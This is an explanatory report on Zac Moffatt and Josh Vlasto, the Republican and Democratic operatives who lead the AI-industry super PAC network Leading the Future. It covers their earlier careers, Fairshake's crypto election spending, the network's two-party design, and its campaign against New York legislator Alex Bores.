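# Zac Moffatt and Josh Vlasto, the leaders of Leading the Future

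## The careers of Zac Moffatt and Josh Vlasto before 2025

Zac Moffatt, a Republican digital strategist, and Josh Vlasto, a Democratic communications consultant, run Leading the Future, a network of political committees that launched in August 2025 to elect candidates friendly to the AI industry. Transformer's *The GOP consultancy at the heart of the industry's AI fight* reports that its donors include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI. One committee, Think Big, works in Democratic races, and another, American Mission, works in Republican ones. Nathan Leamer, who used to work for Moffatt's consulting firm, runs an affiliated nonprofit called Build American AI. Before Leading the Future, Moffatt worked on Republican campaigns and in corporate consulting. Vlasto worked in New York Democratic politics and then for Fairshake, the cryptocurrency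 industry's political network. The AI donors hoped to repeat Fairshake's 2024 success.

Both networks consist mainly of super PACs, US political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections. Since the Supreme Court's *Citizens United* decision of 2010 and related rulings, super PACs have been able to take money from corporations as well as individuals. They must report their donors to the Federal Election Commission. Unlike ordinary political action committees (PACs), they cannot give money to candidates, and they cannot coordinate their spending with them either. Instead, they buy advertising and other services themselves, which the law calls independent expenditures. For example, a super PAC can spend any amount on a television ad against a named senator, provided that the opponent's campaign is not involved. Some nonprofits can also spend on elections, and they do not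 have to name their donors, as the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen explains in *Cryptobros United*, its critical account of crypto money in the 2024 elections.

### Moffatt and Targeted Victory

Moffatt's first prominent post was as associate chief of staff to Michael Bloomberg, after Bloomberg won New York's 2001 mayoral election. He then worked on the 2004 Republican National Convention and on campaigns in New York, Oregon and Rhode Island, and ran the Maryland Republican Party's turnout program for Governor Robert Ehrlich and the Senate candidate Michael Steele, according to his George Washington University faculty biography, *Zac Moffatt*. As director of political education at the Republican National Committee, he ran the party's training in 2008, ClickZ reported in *Mitt Romney Hires Digital Director*. He also worked at Freedom's Watch, a conservative advocacy group.

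In 2009 Moffatt founded Targeted Victory, which sold online advertising and digital strategy to Republican candidates. Personal Democracy Forum names Michael Beach as his co-founder. The firm grew quickly, and by Moffatt's count it worked on more than 40 campaigns in the 2010 elections, including Marco Rubio's Senate run in Florida. In May 2011 he left to become digital director of Mitt Romney's presidential campaign, before most of Romney's Republican rivals had hired anyone in-house for the job.

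Moffatt's biographies describe the Romney operation as a department of more than 150 people with a budget of more than $100 million. Much of that budget was probably for advertising, which Ryan Meerstein, a colleague from Targeted Victory, handled. George Washington University's *Ryan Meerstein* credits him with managing all of the campaign's online ads, "a budget of over $100 million."

Moffatt described how the department worked in a 2012 interview during the campaign, Campaigns & Elections' *Movers & Shakers*. He had drawn two lessons from John McCain's defeat in 2008. The first was that the digital director should be a senior staff member. Romney's was equal in rank to the political and communications directors, and could plan work instead of filling other departments' requests. The second was that a campaign should keep its voter data in one place. Romney's mail, telephone, volunteer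 and online programs all used a single system containing everything the campaign knew about voters, while earlier campaigns had kept separate lists and spent their time merging them.

The central system also changed how the campaign bought ads. Moffatt said he now bought audiences and no longer bought space on particular websites, so he did not care whether he reached a voter on Yahoo, the Drudge Report or a local newspaper's page. He had persuaded the campaign to do this by asking Beth Myers, one of Romney's closest advisers, how it would reach people who had stopped watching live television, as Myers and her team mostly had. Moffatt considered 2012 the first election in which online advertising was used to persuade voters and turn them out, and he expected the digital budget to double by 2016.

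His evidence that the approach was working was less solid, and Romney lost the election. Barack Obama had 27.4 million Facebook followers to Romney's 2.6 million, but Moffatt said that in the fight over Obama's health care law, Romney's page drew 494,000 engagements and Obama's 464,000. He put this at 23% of Romney's followers against 1.7% of Obama's, though on his own numbers Romney's share was 19%. He called follower counts "vanity metrics." But a small following is likely to consist of the most committed supporters, so a high engagement rate is little indication of how many other voters a campaign is reaching.

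Targeted Victory kept growing after the defeat. It went on to work for Speaker Paul Ryan, companies such as FedEx, and the committees that work to elect Republicans to the House and Senate. In 2018 the marketing group Stagwell bought a majority stake, according to MediaPost's *Stagwell Ups Moffatt To Oversee New Comms & Advocacy Division*. Moffatt stayed on as chief executive, and in 2023 he was also a senior adviser to South Carolina senator Tim Scott's presidential campaign. In 2025 Stagwell combined its communications and advocacy agencies into one division and made Moffatt its global chair. The division had more than 1,500 employees and expected net revenue of close to $400 million that year. Stagwell's biography, *Zac Moffatt*, lists the co-launch of Leading the Future alongside this post, so he took on the AI network while holding a senior job at Stagwell.

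Targeted Victory also worked for Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, and that work brought the firm the most criticism. According to Transformer, the Washington Post reported in 2022 that Meta had hired the firm to run a nationwide campaign to turn the public against TikTok, a competitor. Transformer does not attribute any particular act in the campaign to Moffatt. The reporting shows that Targeted Victory was already using the methods of political campaigns for a technology company several years before the AI network existed.

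### Vlasto in New York politics

In 2004, Vlasto went straight from Cornell University to work for Senator Chuck Schumer of New York. He began as a legislative aide for transportation and homeland security and was press secretary from 2007 to 2010. These dates come from a governor's office announcement reposted in Public Personnel Law's *Governor Cuomo announces new administrative appointments* (2015). He was press secretary for Andrew Cuomo's successful 2010 campaign for governor, then deputy communications director in the governor's office and later Cuomo's chief of staff. By October 2015 he had left government and was a vice president at the holding company MacAndrews & Forbes.

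Vlasto later talked about those years in *What is Albany?*, an article in Fieldston News, the student newspaper at his old school. The longest story he told was about New York's same-sex marriage law of 2011. By his account, Cuomo needed three Republican votes in the state Senate and made a bargain with Dean Skelos, the Republican majority leader. Skelos would let the bill come to a vote. In return, Cuomo would keep Democrats from attacking Republicans who opposed it and would try to win over three senators one at a time. On the day of the vote, a Democratic senator began criticizing the Republicans, and Skelos called to say he was pulling the bill. Cuomo got the speech stopped, and the bill passed. Vlasto distinguished being political from being partisan, and said that neither Schumer nor Cuomo had trouble working with the other side. This is a former aide's flattering account of his bosses,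 but it is also his fullest statement of how he thinks about dealing with the other party.

Vlasto moved into consulting and was at the public relations firm Kivvit in December 2020, when Lindsey Boylan, a former state official, accused Cuomo of sexual harassment. He was one of several former aides who advised the governor's office from outside. In August 2021, New York Attorney General Letitia James released a report in which independent investigators concluded that Cuomo had sexually harassed 11 women. City & State's *How the Cuomo administration sought to undermine Lindsey Boylan* (2021) describes what the investigators wrote about each adviser.

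The passages on Vlasto mostly concern Boylan's personnel files, which contained complaints about her from her time in state government. Melissa DeRosa, Cuomo's most senior aide, testified that Vlasto was the first to propose releasing them, in response to tweets Boylan had posted before she made her specific allegation on December 13. DeRosa consulted him and others about whether to release them. The investigators concluded that DeRosa made the decision, and that Vlasto sent the files to the Daily News on December 15 at the direction of either DeRosa or Rich Azzopardi, the governor's spokesman. Vlasto said he had assumed Cuomo approved of the plan, but DeRosa testified that Cuomo learned of it afterward. DeRosa also sent Vlasto and others a draft letter attacking Boylan, which the governor's team decided not to publish. According to an Associated Press story, BTPM's *Ethics groups want investigation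 of free help Cuomo received* (2022), Vlasto worked unpaid and told the investigators that he had declined Cuomo's offer of money. Paul Fishman, a lawyer for the governor's office, rejected the investigators' conclusion that the office had unlawfully retaliated against Boylan.

Vlasto left Kivvit and went into business with Rich Bamberger, another former Cuomo aide. In a December 2024 company announcement, published by Empire Report as *James Martin Joins Bamberger & Vlasto As Managing Director* (2024), the two described themselves as founding partners of the public affairs firm Bamberger & Vlasto. By then Vlasto had been Fairshake's spokesman for a full election cycle.

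### How Fairshake worked in 2024

Fairshake registered as a super PAC in 2023. Its largest donors were the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, the payments company Ripple Labs, and Andreessen Horowitz and its two founders. They wanted Congress to write more favorable rules for digital assets and to restrain the Securities and Exchange Commission, which had brought cases against several of them.

Fairshake raised its money early and made sure politicians knew about it. In December 2023, almost a year before the election, it and two affiliated super PACs announced that they had raised $78 million, according to FactCheck.org's profile *Fairshake*. By the end of January the total exceeded $85 million, more than the National Rifle Association and the gun control group Everytown had raised combined, Fortune (2024) reported. Vlasto told reporters that the group would have "the resources to affect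 races and the makeup of institutions at every level."

Fairshake could influence candidates by announcing its plans, before it had spent anything. When it pledged to enter Maryland's Democratic Senate primary, both leading candidates, David Trone and Angela Alsobrooks, issued statements supporting crypto. Neither had said much about it before, according to Public Citizen. The group opposes the industry's spending, but its account is specific and can be checked.

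Fairshake then divided its work by party. Defend American Jobs backed Republicans and Protect Progress backed Democrats, while the parent committee did most of the attacking. The Washington Times (2024) found that by mid-October Fairshake had passed $39.5 million to the Republican arm and $24.7 million to the Democratic one. The arrangement let a Democratic candidate accept help from a committee that supported only Democrats, though the same donors were paying for Republicans elsewhere. It also meant the industry would have allies in whichever party won. In primaries, the Democratic arm picked candidates who had already expressed support for crypto. It spent $2.4 million on Shomari Figures in Alabama and $962,000 on Julie Johnson in Texas. Both had favorable passages about crypto on their campaign websites, and both won.

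Axios reviewed 59 ads that the three committees ran between September 1 and October 24 and found no mention of cryptocurrency or blockchain (*No crypto talk in the election ads crypto paid for*, 2024). The ads covered subjects already on voters' minds, such as inflation, immigration, health care and China. Protect Progress praised Elissa Slotkin, a Democrat running for the Senate in Michigan, for securing the border, and Defend American Jobs ran ads in Ohio about protecting Social Security. Matthew Erickson, a campaign consultant, told Axios that this was normal because an industry that enters an election wants its allies to win and doesn't need to persuade voters of its agenda. He conceded that the practice left voters little chance of working out whose interests were behind an ad.

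Defeating candidates was the most expensive part of the method. Katie Porter, a progressive congresswoman from California, ran in the March 2024 primary for an open Senate seat. Fairshake spent $10,044,813 against her and nothing in support of her opponents, according to Follow the Crypto's *California Senate election*. CoinDesk's *Crypto Political Group Fairshake Targets California Senate Candidate Katie Porter* (2024) reported that the group's first ad accused her of taking campaign money from big banks, drug companies and oil companies. Google later took down one of the group's ads for breaking its advertising policies. Porter had taken no real position on crypto, but Fairshake reportedly saw her as a likely ally of Senator Elizabeth Warren, one of the industry's sharpest critics. When Porter lost and blamed billionaires' attack ads, Vlasto replied, "Thank you, Katie Porter, for giving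 Fairshake credit for your loss."

Sherrod Brown, a Democratic senator from Ohio, was a much larger target. He was an outspoken critic of crypto and chaired the Senate Banking Committee, through which much of the industry's legislation had to pass. Defend American Jobs spent $40.13 million to help his Republican challenger, Bernie Moreno, who had founded a blockchain company. Brown had raised about $53 million in direct contributions to Moreno's $16 million, so the crypto money closed much of the gap, as CryptoNewz (2024) pointed out that September. The spending also angered prominent Democrats and lost Fairshake the goodwill of one of its own large donors. Moreno won, and within a day Defend American Jobs took credit, saying of Brown in a statement quoted by Fortune (2024) that "thanks to our efforts, he will be leaving the Senate."

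It is hard to establish how much of that credit Fairshake deserved. Campaign advertising in the Ohio race came to $477 million, according to Signal Cleveland, so the crypto money was equal to about 8% of the total, and Brown was defending a seat in a state that Donald Trump had carried in 2020. Tim Scott, by then chairman of the Banking Committee himself, still told a crypto conference in 2025 that the industry had "literally" put Moreno in the Senate. Having senators believe this was nearly as useful to Fairshake as having actually decided the race.

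Some people inside the industry were more skeptical. Mueller (2025), in *Did crypto get unlikely help becoming a campaign kingmaker?*, found that 61 of the 65 races in which Fairshake's committees spent money had also drawn spending from the American Israel Public Affairs Committee (AIPAC), its super PAC or its employees. AIPAC's super PAC spent $9.87 million against Jamaal Bowman, a New York congressman, and Fairshake joined a month later with $2.08 million. A person who knew of Fairshake's internal discussions told Mueller that it entered races like these largely for the headline, expecting a sure win. A Fairshake spokesperson called the account "all BS." One crypto advocate told Mueller that the aim was a reputation: "You should never dare cross them, because it's the end of you." The overlap with AIPAC is weaker evidence than it seems, because AIPAC endorsed 361 candidates and was bound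 to be involved in most places. And in the expensive Senate races in Ohio, Michigan and Arizona, Fairshake spent heavily where AIPAC spent little or nothing. But if Fairshake did favor likely winners, its record of victories overstates its power to change results.

The three committees spent about $133 million, according to Protos' *How much Fairshake and its affiliates spent in your state*. In September 2024, only the main super PACs for Trump and Kamala Harris were spending more, according to Moore's *The Crypto Industry Could Decide the Fate of the Senate* (2024). In 2025, Congress passed the industry's bill on stablecoins, which are digital tokens that stand in for dollars. Slotkin voted for it, as did Ruben Gallego, the Arizona Democrat whom Fairshake had also helped elect to the Senate. Fairshake had nearly $200 million for the 2026 elections and used the same method. In Illinois, it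 attacked Juliana Stratton, a Democratic Senate candidate, by linking her to a convicted former speaker of the state House, again without mentioning crypto, according to Axios' *Crypto industry quietly powers negative campaign ads in Illinois* (2026).

Vlasto's best-documented role at Fairshake was spokesman. News organizations quoted him in that role throughout 2024, and in 2025 he also spoke for the Cedar Innovation Fund, an affiliated nonprofit. NOTUS, in *The AI Super PAC Fight That Might Shape the Midterms*, calls him a former adviser to Fairshake, while Transformer still described him as a spokesperson after Leading the Future had begun its work. He may well have helped choose Fairshake's targets, but no public record shows that he did, and the group's donors have refused to discuss who hired whom. In *Fairshake*, a profile carried by Boorghani, Vlasto said that the group had "consultants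 and advisors on both sides of the aisle" and took input from its supporters in the industry. Asked how decisions were made, he answered, "I'm not getting into the sort of day-to-day."

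## The launch in 2025 and the choice of a leader from each party

Leading the Future grew out of talks between Collin McCune, the head of government affairs at Andreessen Horowitz, and Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, who had earlier helped launch Fairshake. Quiroz-Gutierrez's *OpenAI's president and Andreessen Horowitz are helping lead a $100 million Silicon Valley push* (2025) reported that both companies had supported a ten-year ban on states passing their own AI laws. The House passed the ban as part of a large tax and immigration bill, but the Senate removed it in July 2025 after members of both parties objected. Leading the Future launched publicly the following month.

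Lehane's part in it later became awkward for OpenAI. The Revolving Door Project, a watchdog group, quotes a Wall Street Journal report that he took part in "initial conversations" about shaping policy in the industry's favor. In June 2026, OpenAI said it did not direct the network or have "visibility into their operations." The watchdog group considers this a contradiction, but both accounts could be true, since Lehane might have helped at the start and then stepped back. An OpenAI spokesperson said roughly this in Transformer's *OpenAI isn't being consistently candid about Leading the Future*. Lehane told another outlet that OpenAI wasn't "so much into the tactics."

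### The August 2025 announcement

The network announced commitments of more than $100 million. Its founding donors were Andreessen Horowitz, Greg Brockman and his wife Anna, the investors Ron Conway and Joe Lonsdale, and the AI search company Perplexity.

The money came in more slowly, and from fewer people, than the announcement suggested. Leading the Future reported raising $50.1 million in 2025, according to Axios' *The AI influence network's power players* (2026), though by February 2026 it was announcing a total of more than $125 million. Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, a tracker of political spending, lists the largest contributions. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of Andreessen Horowitz, each gave $12.5 million in August 2025 and again in February 2026. The Brockmans each gave $12.5 million in September 2025. These four people supplied $75 million of the $80.8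 million that the network's super PACs had reported raising by late in the campaign. Conway gave $500,000. The announced totals may also include unpaid pledges and undisclosed gifts to the affiliated nonprofit.

Moffatt and Vlasto introduced the network in a joint statement to the Wall Street Journal. "There is a vast force out there that's looking to slow down AI deployment," they said. They accused this force of trying to keep American workers from benefiting from AI and to "erect a patchwork of regulation." They called their network "the counterforce."

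Vlasto was more specific about the opposition in an interview for the Washington Post's *Funding battle to influence US politicians and voters over AI* (2025). He meant the people the industry calls "doomers," who believe that AI could become powerful enough to threaten human survival and want Congress to regulate it. Many have ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement now largely concerned with such dangers. Vlasto described them as a formidable opponent that had spent a decade building think tanks and policy organizations. However, "vast" described their research and advocacy better than their power in campaigns, because they did not yet have an election fund to match the industry's.

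Chris MacKenzie of Americans for Responsible Innovation, which supports AI regulation, told the Post that the money would work mainly as a threat, because lawmakers only had to know that $100 million was available for attack ads. Michael Kleinman of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, saw the effort as a desperate response to the defeat in the Senate and predicted that it would fail.

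Georgia CEO's *AI Industry Launches "Leading the Future" to Drive U.S. AI Leadership* (2025) reprints the launch release. The network promised to support policies that "unlock" AI's economic benefits and to oppose those that would "stifle innovation," let China overtake the United States in AI, or make it harder to bring AI's benefits into the world. It would also oppose the politicians behind such policies. Few politicians say they want to stifle innovation, so these criteria gave little idea of which bills the network would oppose. SiliconANGLE's *Silicon Valley AI leaders launch $100M Leading the Future super-PAC* (2025) reports that the network also said it supported "sensible guardrails," but it did not specify which ones. A person familiar with the plans was more specific, telling the Post that the network would concentrate on states whose bills seemed to follow the doomers' agenda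 or slow AI down, and on counties that made it hard to build AI infrastructure. It would start in New York, California, Illinois and Ohio.

### Who does what

Leading the Future raises most of the network's money and passes much of it to its two party committees, Think Big for Democratic races and American Mission for Republican ones. In the second quarter of 2026 it sent them $10 million each, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026). The network also works through state committees. In March 2026 it gave $3 million to American Mission Florida, whose chairman is the Sarasota County property appraiser. WUSF (2026), a Florida public radio station, found that the committee had no other funding, but the station could not establish why a county official with no apparent ties to the AI industry was running it. Late in the campaign the network added another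 super PAC, Building the Future, to support candidates who favor data centers.

Build American AI runs advertising about AI policy, aimed at Congress and the states, while the super PACs try to elect or defeat candidates. When Axios reported the group's creation in *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025), the group planned to spend at least $10 million on ads by the following spring. The plans in the launch release also included scorecards rating legislators, grassroots organizing and quick replies to critics.

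Much of the nonprofit's known leadership comes from Moffatt's firm, Targeted Victory. Nathan Leamer, who runs the nonprofit, was the firm's vice president of public affairs. Jill Barclay, listed as the nonprofit's president in company filings, was a managing director there. Transformer also found that Barclay had been treasurer of a group that funded attacks on politicians who seemed skeptical of crypto. Another former Targeted Victory executive, Josh Arnold, joined Andreessen Horowitz in 2025 and registered as a lobbyist on AI. Transformer was looking for Targeted Victory alumni, so its list is bound to overrepresent them. Even so, the nonprofit seems to have come much more from Moffatt's professional circle than from Vlasto's.

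Moffatt and Vlasto appear to lead the network as equals. Axios called them "co-heads" in October 2025 and called Vlasto "co-leader" in May 2026. Moffatt's Stagwell biography credits him with co-launching the network, while Popular Information's *AI industry taps January 6 operative to run $100 million campaign* says the PAC hired both men. The difference would affect how much of the strategy can be attributed to them rather than to the donors. The network told Transformer that Moffatt and Vlasto alone make every decision about candidates, policy and operations, but it was answering questions about OpenAI's involvement and had a reason to stress its leaders' independence.

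None of this shows how Moffatt and Vlasto divide the work. Both men put their names to the attack on Alex Bores, the New York Democrat who was the network's first target, and both spoke for Build American AI when it launched. But Vlasto was the one who spoke when the network endorsed three Democrats in May 2026, which slightly supports the natural guess that he runs Think Big and Moffatt runs American Mission.

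### Why one leader from each party

Moffatt and Vlasto have explained why the network backs candidates from both parties, but the reasons for putting one operative from each party in charge are mostly inferred.

The stated reason for choosing a leader from each party is that the industry wants a federal AI law, which will need support from both parties to pass. In Axios' *Scoop* (2026), Vlasto said that the network was building "a broad coalition of policymakers" who would "work together" to pass a national framework, meaning a single federal AI law in place of differing state ones. The industry had good reason to seek votes from both parties. Most bills need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes to overcome a filibuster, and Republicans held only 53 seats. The ban on state AI laws needed only a simple majority because it was part of a budget bill, but the ban still failed because some Republicans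 also opposed it.

Having a leader from each party could also help the network keep its influence when control of Congress changes. The network's website described its goal as "enduring infrastructure" and not just short-term victories, and infrastructure tied to one party would lose much of its value whenever that party lost its majority. Neither leader has publicly given this as the reason for the pairing, but it was a practical concern by the spring of 2026, when some Republicans feared losing both the House and the Senate, according to Popular Information.

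In safe seats, one party is almost certain to win, so its primary decides who holds them. Popular Information points out that the first Democrats the network supported, Jesse Jackson Jr. and Melissa Bean, were running in Illinois districts that a Republican was unlikely to win. To influence who represented those districts, the network had to take part in a Democratic primary, where help from a Republican group could easily have hurt a candidate. This is a strong argument for having two committees but a weaker one for having two leaders, because few voters know who runs a super PAC. A Democratic leader is more likely to be useful in private, with candidates and consultants who would be wary of a call from Moffatt.

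The pairing may also protect the donors, several of whom have close ties to Trump. Andreessen and Horowitz gave millions to a super PAC supporting him in 2024. In the fall of 2025, the Brockmans gave $25 million to MAGA Inc., Trump's main super PAC, and the same amount to Leading the Future, according to NOTUS's *A New Generation of MAGA Megadonors Is Emerging*. With these donors and only a Republican strategist as its leader, the network would have looked to many Democrats like part of Trump's operation.

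Leading the Future also had at least one important Democratic donor to keep. Conway had given Fairshake $500,000 but broke with it in 2024, when it bought $12 million of ads backing Senator Sherrod Brown's Republican challenger shortly before Conway was due to meet Chuck Schumer about crypto legislation. *AI Industry Picks up Crypto's Big Money Playbook* (Moore, 2025) describes the angry email Conway sent to Fairshake's other backers. A Democratic co-leader might have reassured Conway about the AI network, although Vlasto, a former Schumer aide, was already Fairshake's spokesman when Conway broke with it.

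A simpler explanation is that the donors already knew these people. Andreessen Horowitz had funded Fairshake while Vlasto was its spokesman, and a Targeted Victory vice president ran Stand With Crypto, a group that scored candidates on their support for the industry. The firm wanted to repeat the crypto campaign and may have turned to people who had worked on it, ending up with a bipartisan pair partly for that reason.

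### The White House objection

Republicans were the first to object seriously to the arrangement. In October 2025, NBC News reported that the White House was unhappy about AI industry donations to Leading the Future, according to Transformer's *What's happened to MAGA's $100m AI push?*. Some of Trump's own major donors backed the group, yet it was prepared to help Democrats, and one of its leaders had worked for Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader.

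The quarrel was mainly about control of the House, since Trump and the network largely agreed on AI policy. At the launch, the Wall Street Journal had reported that the network's positions would mostly match those of David Sacks, then Trump's AI and crypto czar, and Trump also favored a single national standard. But a Democrat who supports the industry's AI bill will still vote for a Democratic speaker, and a Democratic House can block the rest of a president's agenda and investigate his administration. Trump therefore had to care which party held the majority, even though the industry did not. This is a drawback of the bipartisan design, and choosing a different Democrat to share the leadership would not have removed it.

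Leading the Future kept Vlasto and kept endorsing Democrats, but in February 2026 it also pledged $5 million to support Byron Donalds, a Republican congressman whom Trump had endorsed for governor of Florida. Popular Information relays reports that the network hoped this would strengthen its relationship with the White House. The network's Republican super PAC ran ads about Trump's endorsement that didn't mention AI, according to Insurance Journal's *Rival AI PACs Spend Big in Florida to Sway Trump's Governor Pick* (2026). The network also had a policy motive, because Governor Ron DeSantis had pushed for stronger AI regulation and the next governor would decide whether to continue.

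Despite the pledge, Trump's allies set up their own group. At the end of March 2026, Taylor Budowich, a former White House deputy chief of staff who had led MAGA Inc., launched the Innovation Council with plans to spend $100 million. Birnbaum (2026) reported in *Group plans $100 million Midterm effort to back Trump AI agenda* that the group would score lawmakers on their support for Trump's AI agenda and would not reveal its donors. Sacks endorsed it. Budowich told Fox News, for *New pro-AI group backed by Trump allies plans $100M midterm spending push*, that "the cavalry is coming" for policymakers who stood with the president and that the group would hold the others accountable. Popular Information and Transformer treat the group as a response to the complaints about Leading the Future.

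For at least its first three months, the group was not much of a rival, and the White House's displeasure had not yet led to a visible competing campaign in the primaries. In June, Transformer searched federal and state records and found no election spending by the group and no advertising on Meta or Google. The group had posted a YouTube video about American AI companies, which had 15 views. In April, one of its officers had filed to dissolve the nonprofit, then withdrawn the filing 11 minutes later. A spokesperson said that earlier reports about the group's spending and structure remained accurate. The group may have been doing undisclosed work or saving its money for the fall.

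### Public First and its two leaders

The more active opponent was Public First, a network with the same bipartisan design that supports candidates who favor stronger AI safeguards. Two former members of Congress, Brad Carson, a Democrat from Oklahoma, and Chris Stewart, a Republican from Utah, announced it in late November 2025. They presented it as a response to the industry's $100 million, according to the Institute for Family Studies' *New bipartisan super PAC network aims to put the brakes on AI*. The AI company Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI, later gave $20 million to the network's nonprofit, Public First Action. By the end of June 2026 the group said it had raised $80 million, as Axios reported in *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026).

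The blogger danieleth argued in *Public First changes the AI Super PAC Landscape* that Public First could compete with less money than Leading the Future. Polls showed that voters in both parties wanted more regulation. With large donors on both sides of the issue, a politician could side with the voters and still find support.

Meta is funding its own AI super PACs and has also split them by party. Its network involves a veteran Republican operative and a Democratic consulting firm.

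| Network | Aim | Republican side | Democratic side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairshake | Favorable rules for crypto | Defend American Jobs | Protect Progress |
| Leading the Future | A single federal AI law | American Mission; Moffatt | Think Big; Vlasto |
| Public First | Stronger AI safeguards | Defending Our Values; Stewart | Jobs and Democracy; Carson |
| Meta's network | Lighter state regulation of AI | Forge the Future; Brian Baker | Making Our Tomorrow; Hilltop Public Solutions |

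Groups with opposing aims use this design, so readers can infer little from it about what any of them wants from AI policy. It seems to be a response to how American elections and legislatures work, and it suits an issue on which neither party has a settled position. The four cases are not independent evidence that the design works, because Leading the Future copied Fairshake and Public First was formed in response to Leading the Future.

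Public First makes fuller use of its two leaders than Leading the Future does. Carson leads its Democratic super PAC and Stewart its Republican one, according to Citation Needed's *Public First*, and each can speak to his own party as someone who has won elections in it. When both AI networks backed Donalds in Florida, Stewart made the case for Public First, telling Bloomberg that Donalds believed states should have a role in regulating AI. Leading the Future's comment came from a spokesperson, Jesse Hunt. Moffatt and Vlasto have never held elected office, and much of what they have said publicly about the network has come in joint statements, with no difference in message between the Republican and the Democrat.

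## Their public case for one national AI law, and the campaign against Alex Bores

Between November 2025 and July 2026, Moffatt and Vlasto argued that Congress should write one set of rules for AI so that companies would not face a different set in every state. Over the same months, their network spent about $8.2 million to keep Alex Bores out of Congress. Bores, a Democratic New York State Assembly member, had sponsored the RAISE Act, one of the first state laws on the safety of advanced AI.

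### The argument for a single federal law

AI companies generally offer the same model across the whole country, so a developer has to satisfy every state that regulates it. If the rules conflict, it must maintain different versions or follow the strictest rule everywhere, which lets one legislature set policy for the other 49 states. New York's RAISE Act nearly created such a conflict. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 covered different companies from California's AI safety law, SB 53, and set much higher fines. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53* concludes that the original bill could have created "meaningfully different compliance regimes on opposite coasts."

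Moffatt and Vlasto connected this problem to competition with China and to jobs. In a joint statement in November 2025, quoted in Newsio's *AI industry-backed super PAC targets New York Democrat in opening shot* (2025), they said that Bores's legislation would "handcuff" America's edge in AI. Vlasto told Weigel (2025), in *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury*, that AI could create jobs and improve health care and education, and that somebody would have to manage its effects on children, privacy, intellectual property and employment. He asked whether people would rather have the United States or China control that process. On this view, safety rules depend on American companies staying ahead, because a country that falls behind will have to live with technology designed under another country's rules.

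Vlasto also wanted Congress to hurry. In CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections* (2026), he said that AI was still in its "early innings" but that people were adopting it quickly.

The objection to a patchwork of state laws supports any uniform law, even a strict one, while the China argument supports only rules that don't slow companies down, whoever writes them. A demanding federal law would end the patchwork but make it harder for American companies to compete with China. The two men also put no figure on the costs or lost jobs in these statements, and the laws in dispute mostly applied to a handful of very large developers. Their case is stronger as a warning about dozens of states passing conflicting laws than as a complaint about New York's.

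They said little about what the federal law should contain. In April 2026 they told Axios (*AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up*) that they would judge candidates by their commitment to a national framework that "creates American jobs and protects the safety of users, families, and communities." Supporters of almost any AI bill could claim that it serves these goals. The statement left open whether companies would have to test their models before release, which agency would enforce the rules, and how large the penalties would be.

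It also left open whether a federal law would set a minimum that states could exceed or override state rules altogether. Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman from California, told CNBC that many Democrats had recently backed an online child safety bill whose federal privacy standards were a minimum. An AI law of that kind would leave the RAISE Act in force, but companies would still face the differing state rules that Moffatt and Vlasto objected to.

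### What each man told his own party

Moffatt praised the Trump administration's vision and conservative "champions" in comments to Breitbart. In the spring of 2026, he told Fox News that the Leading the Future network was supporting "pro-innovation candidates who understand the need for a national regulatory framework." He was announcing support for three candidates in Republican House primaries, two of whom Trump had endorsed, and his statement did not mention safety or children.

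Vlasto emphasized different points when he announced the endorsement of three Democrats that May. He told Axios that the network wanted policymakers who believed in "putting the politics and extremes aside," and that its candidates would pass a framework protecting "kids, users and communities." All three had called for AI regulation, for reasons that included privacy and the environment.

The policy was the same in both cases. Moffatt had put his name to the April statement about the safety of families, and Vlasto also talked about beating China. The appeal to rise above politics was not aimed only at Democrats either. The network's spokesman, Jesse Hunt, had told NOTUS in January that it would back leaders who "set aside politics." But "national framework" was vague enough that Republicans could take it as a promise to override state laws and Democrats could take it as a promise of new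 protections. The two parties might not discover their disagreement until Congress started drafting a bill.

The network's ads varied much more than its leaders' statements did. In December 2025, American Mission promoted Chris Gober, a House candidate in Texas, as a "Trump conservative," Gold reports in *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads*. A month later, Think Big attacked Bores in Manhattan by linking him to Trump's deportations.

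### The race in Manhattan

Bores worked in the technology industry for nearly a decade, including at the data company Palantir, before he ran for the Assembly in 2022. In October 2025 he entered the Democratic primary to replace the retiring Jerry Nadler in New York's 12th Congressional District, a safe Democratic seat that runs from 14th Street to the top of Central Park. Weigel wrote that Bores "wasn't even close to frontrunner status" when the network chose him as its first target.

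Moffatt and Vlasto announced that choice on November 17 and accused Bores of pushing "ideological and politically motivated legislation." In *Silicon Valley Is Spending $10 Million Against My Campaign*, Bores (2026) wrote that the network first pledged to spend "millions" against him and three weeks later raised this to at least $10 million. He also wrote that its founders had publicly said they wanted to "make an example" of him, but he gave no source for the quotation.

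The first attack ad, in December, was about AI, a departure from Fairshake's practice of avoiding its donors' own subject. Its message was that laws like the RAISE Act would create a "chaotic patchwork of state rules that would crush innovation," as Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* reported. Think Big spent nearly $120,000 on the ad and then switched to immigration.

The second ad, in January 2026, concerned Palantir's work for Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the agency that carries out deportations. The narrator said "ICE is powered by Bores' tech," according to Wright's *How allies of AI are ramping up their political donations*. Think Big also claimed that Bores had made hundreds of thousands of dollars building and selling technology for the agency. The ad had little to do with AI policy, but its claims could damage Bores in a heavily Democratic district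 where most of the candidates wanted to abolish ICE.

Bores's campaign sent Think Big a cease-and-desist letter calling the claims "false and defamatory," and also wrote to the television stations. City & State's *Alex Bores vs. AI in NY-12* (2026) describes the dispute. Bores said that he had never worked on the ICE contract, had refused to include immigration work in a Justice Department project, and had left Palantir because of its work for ICE. His time there overlapped with the contract, and the controversy over it had begun well before he left. The overlap shows that he worked for a company that served ICE, but not that he built or sold the technology himself, as Think Big alleged.

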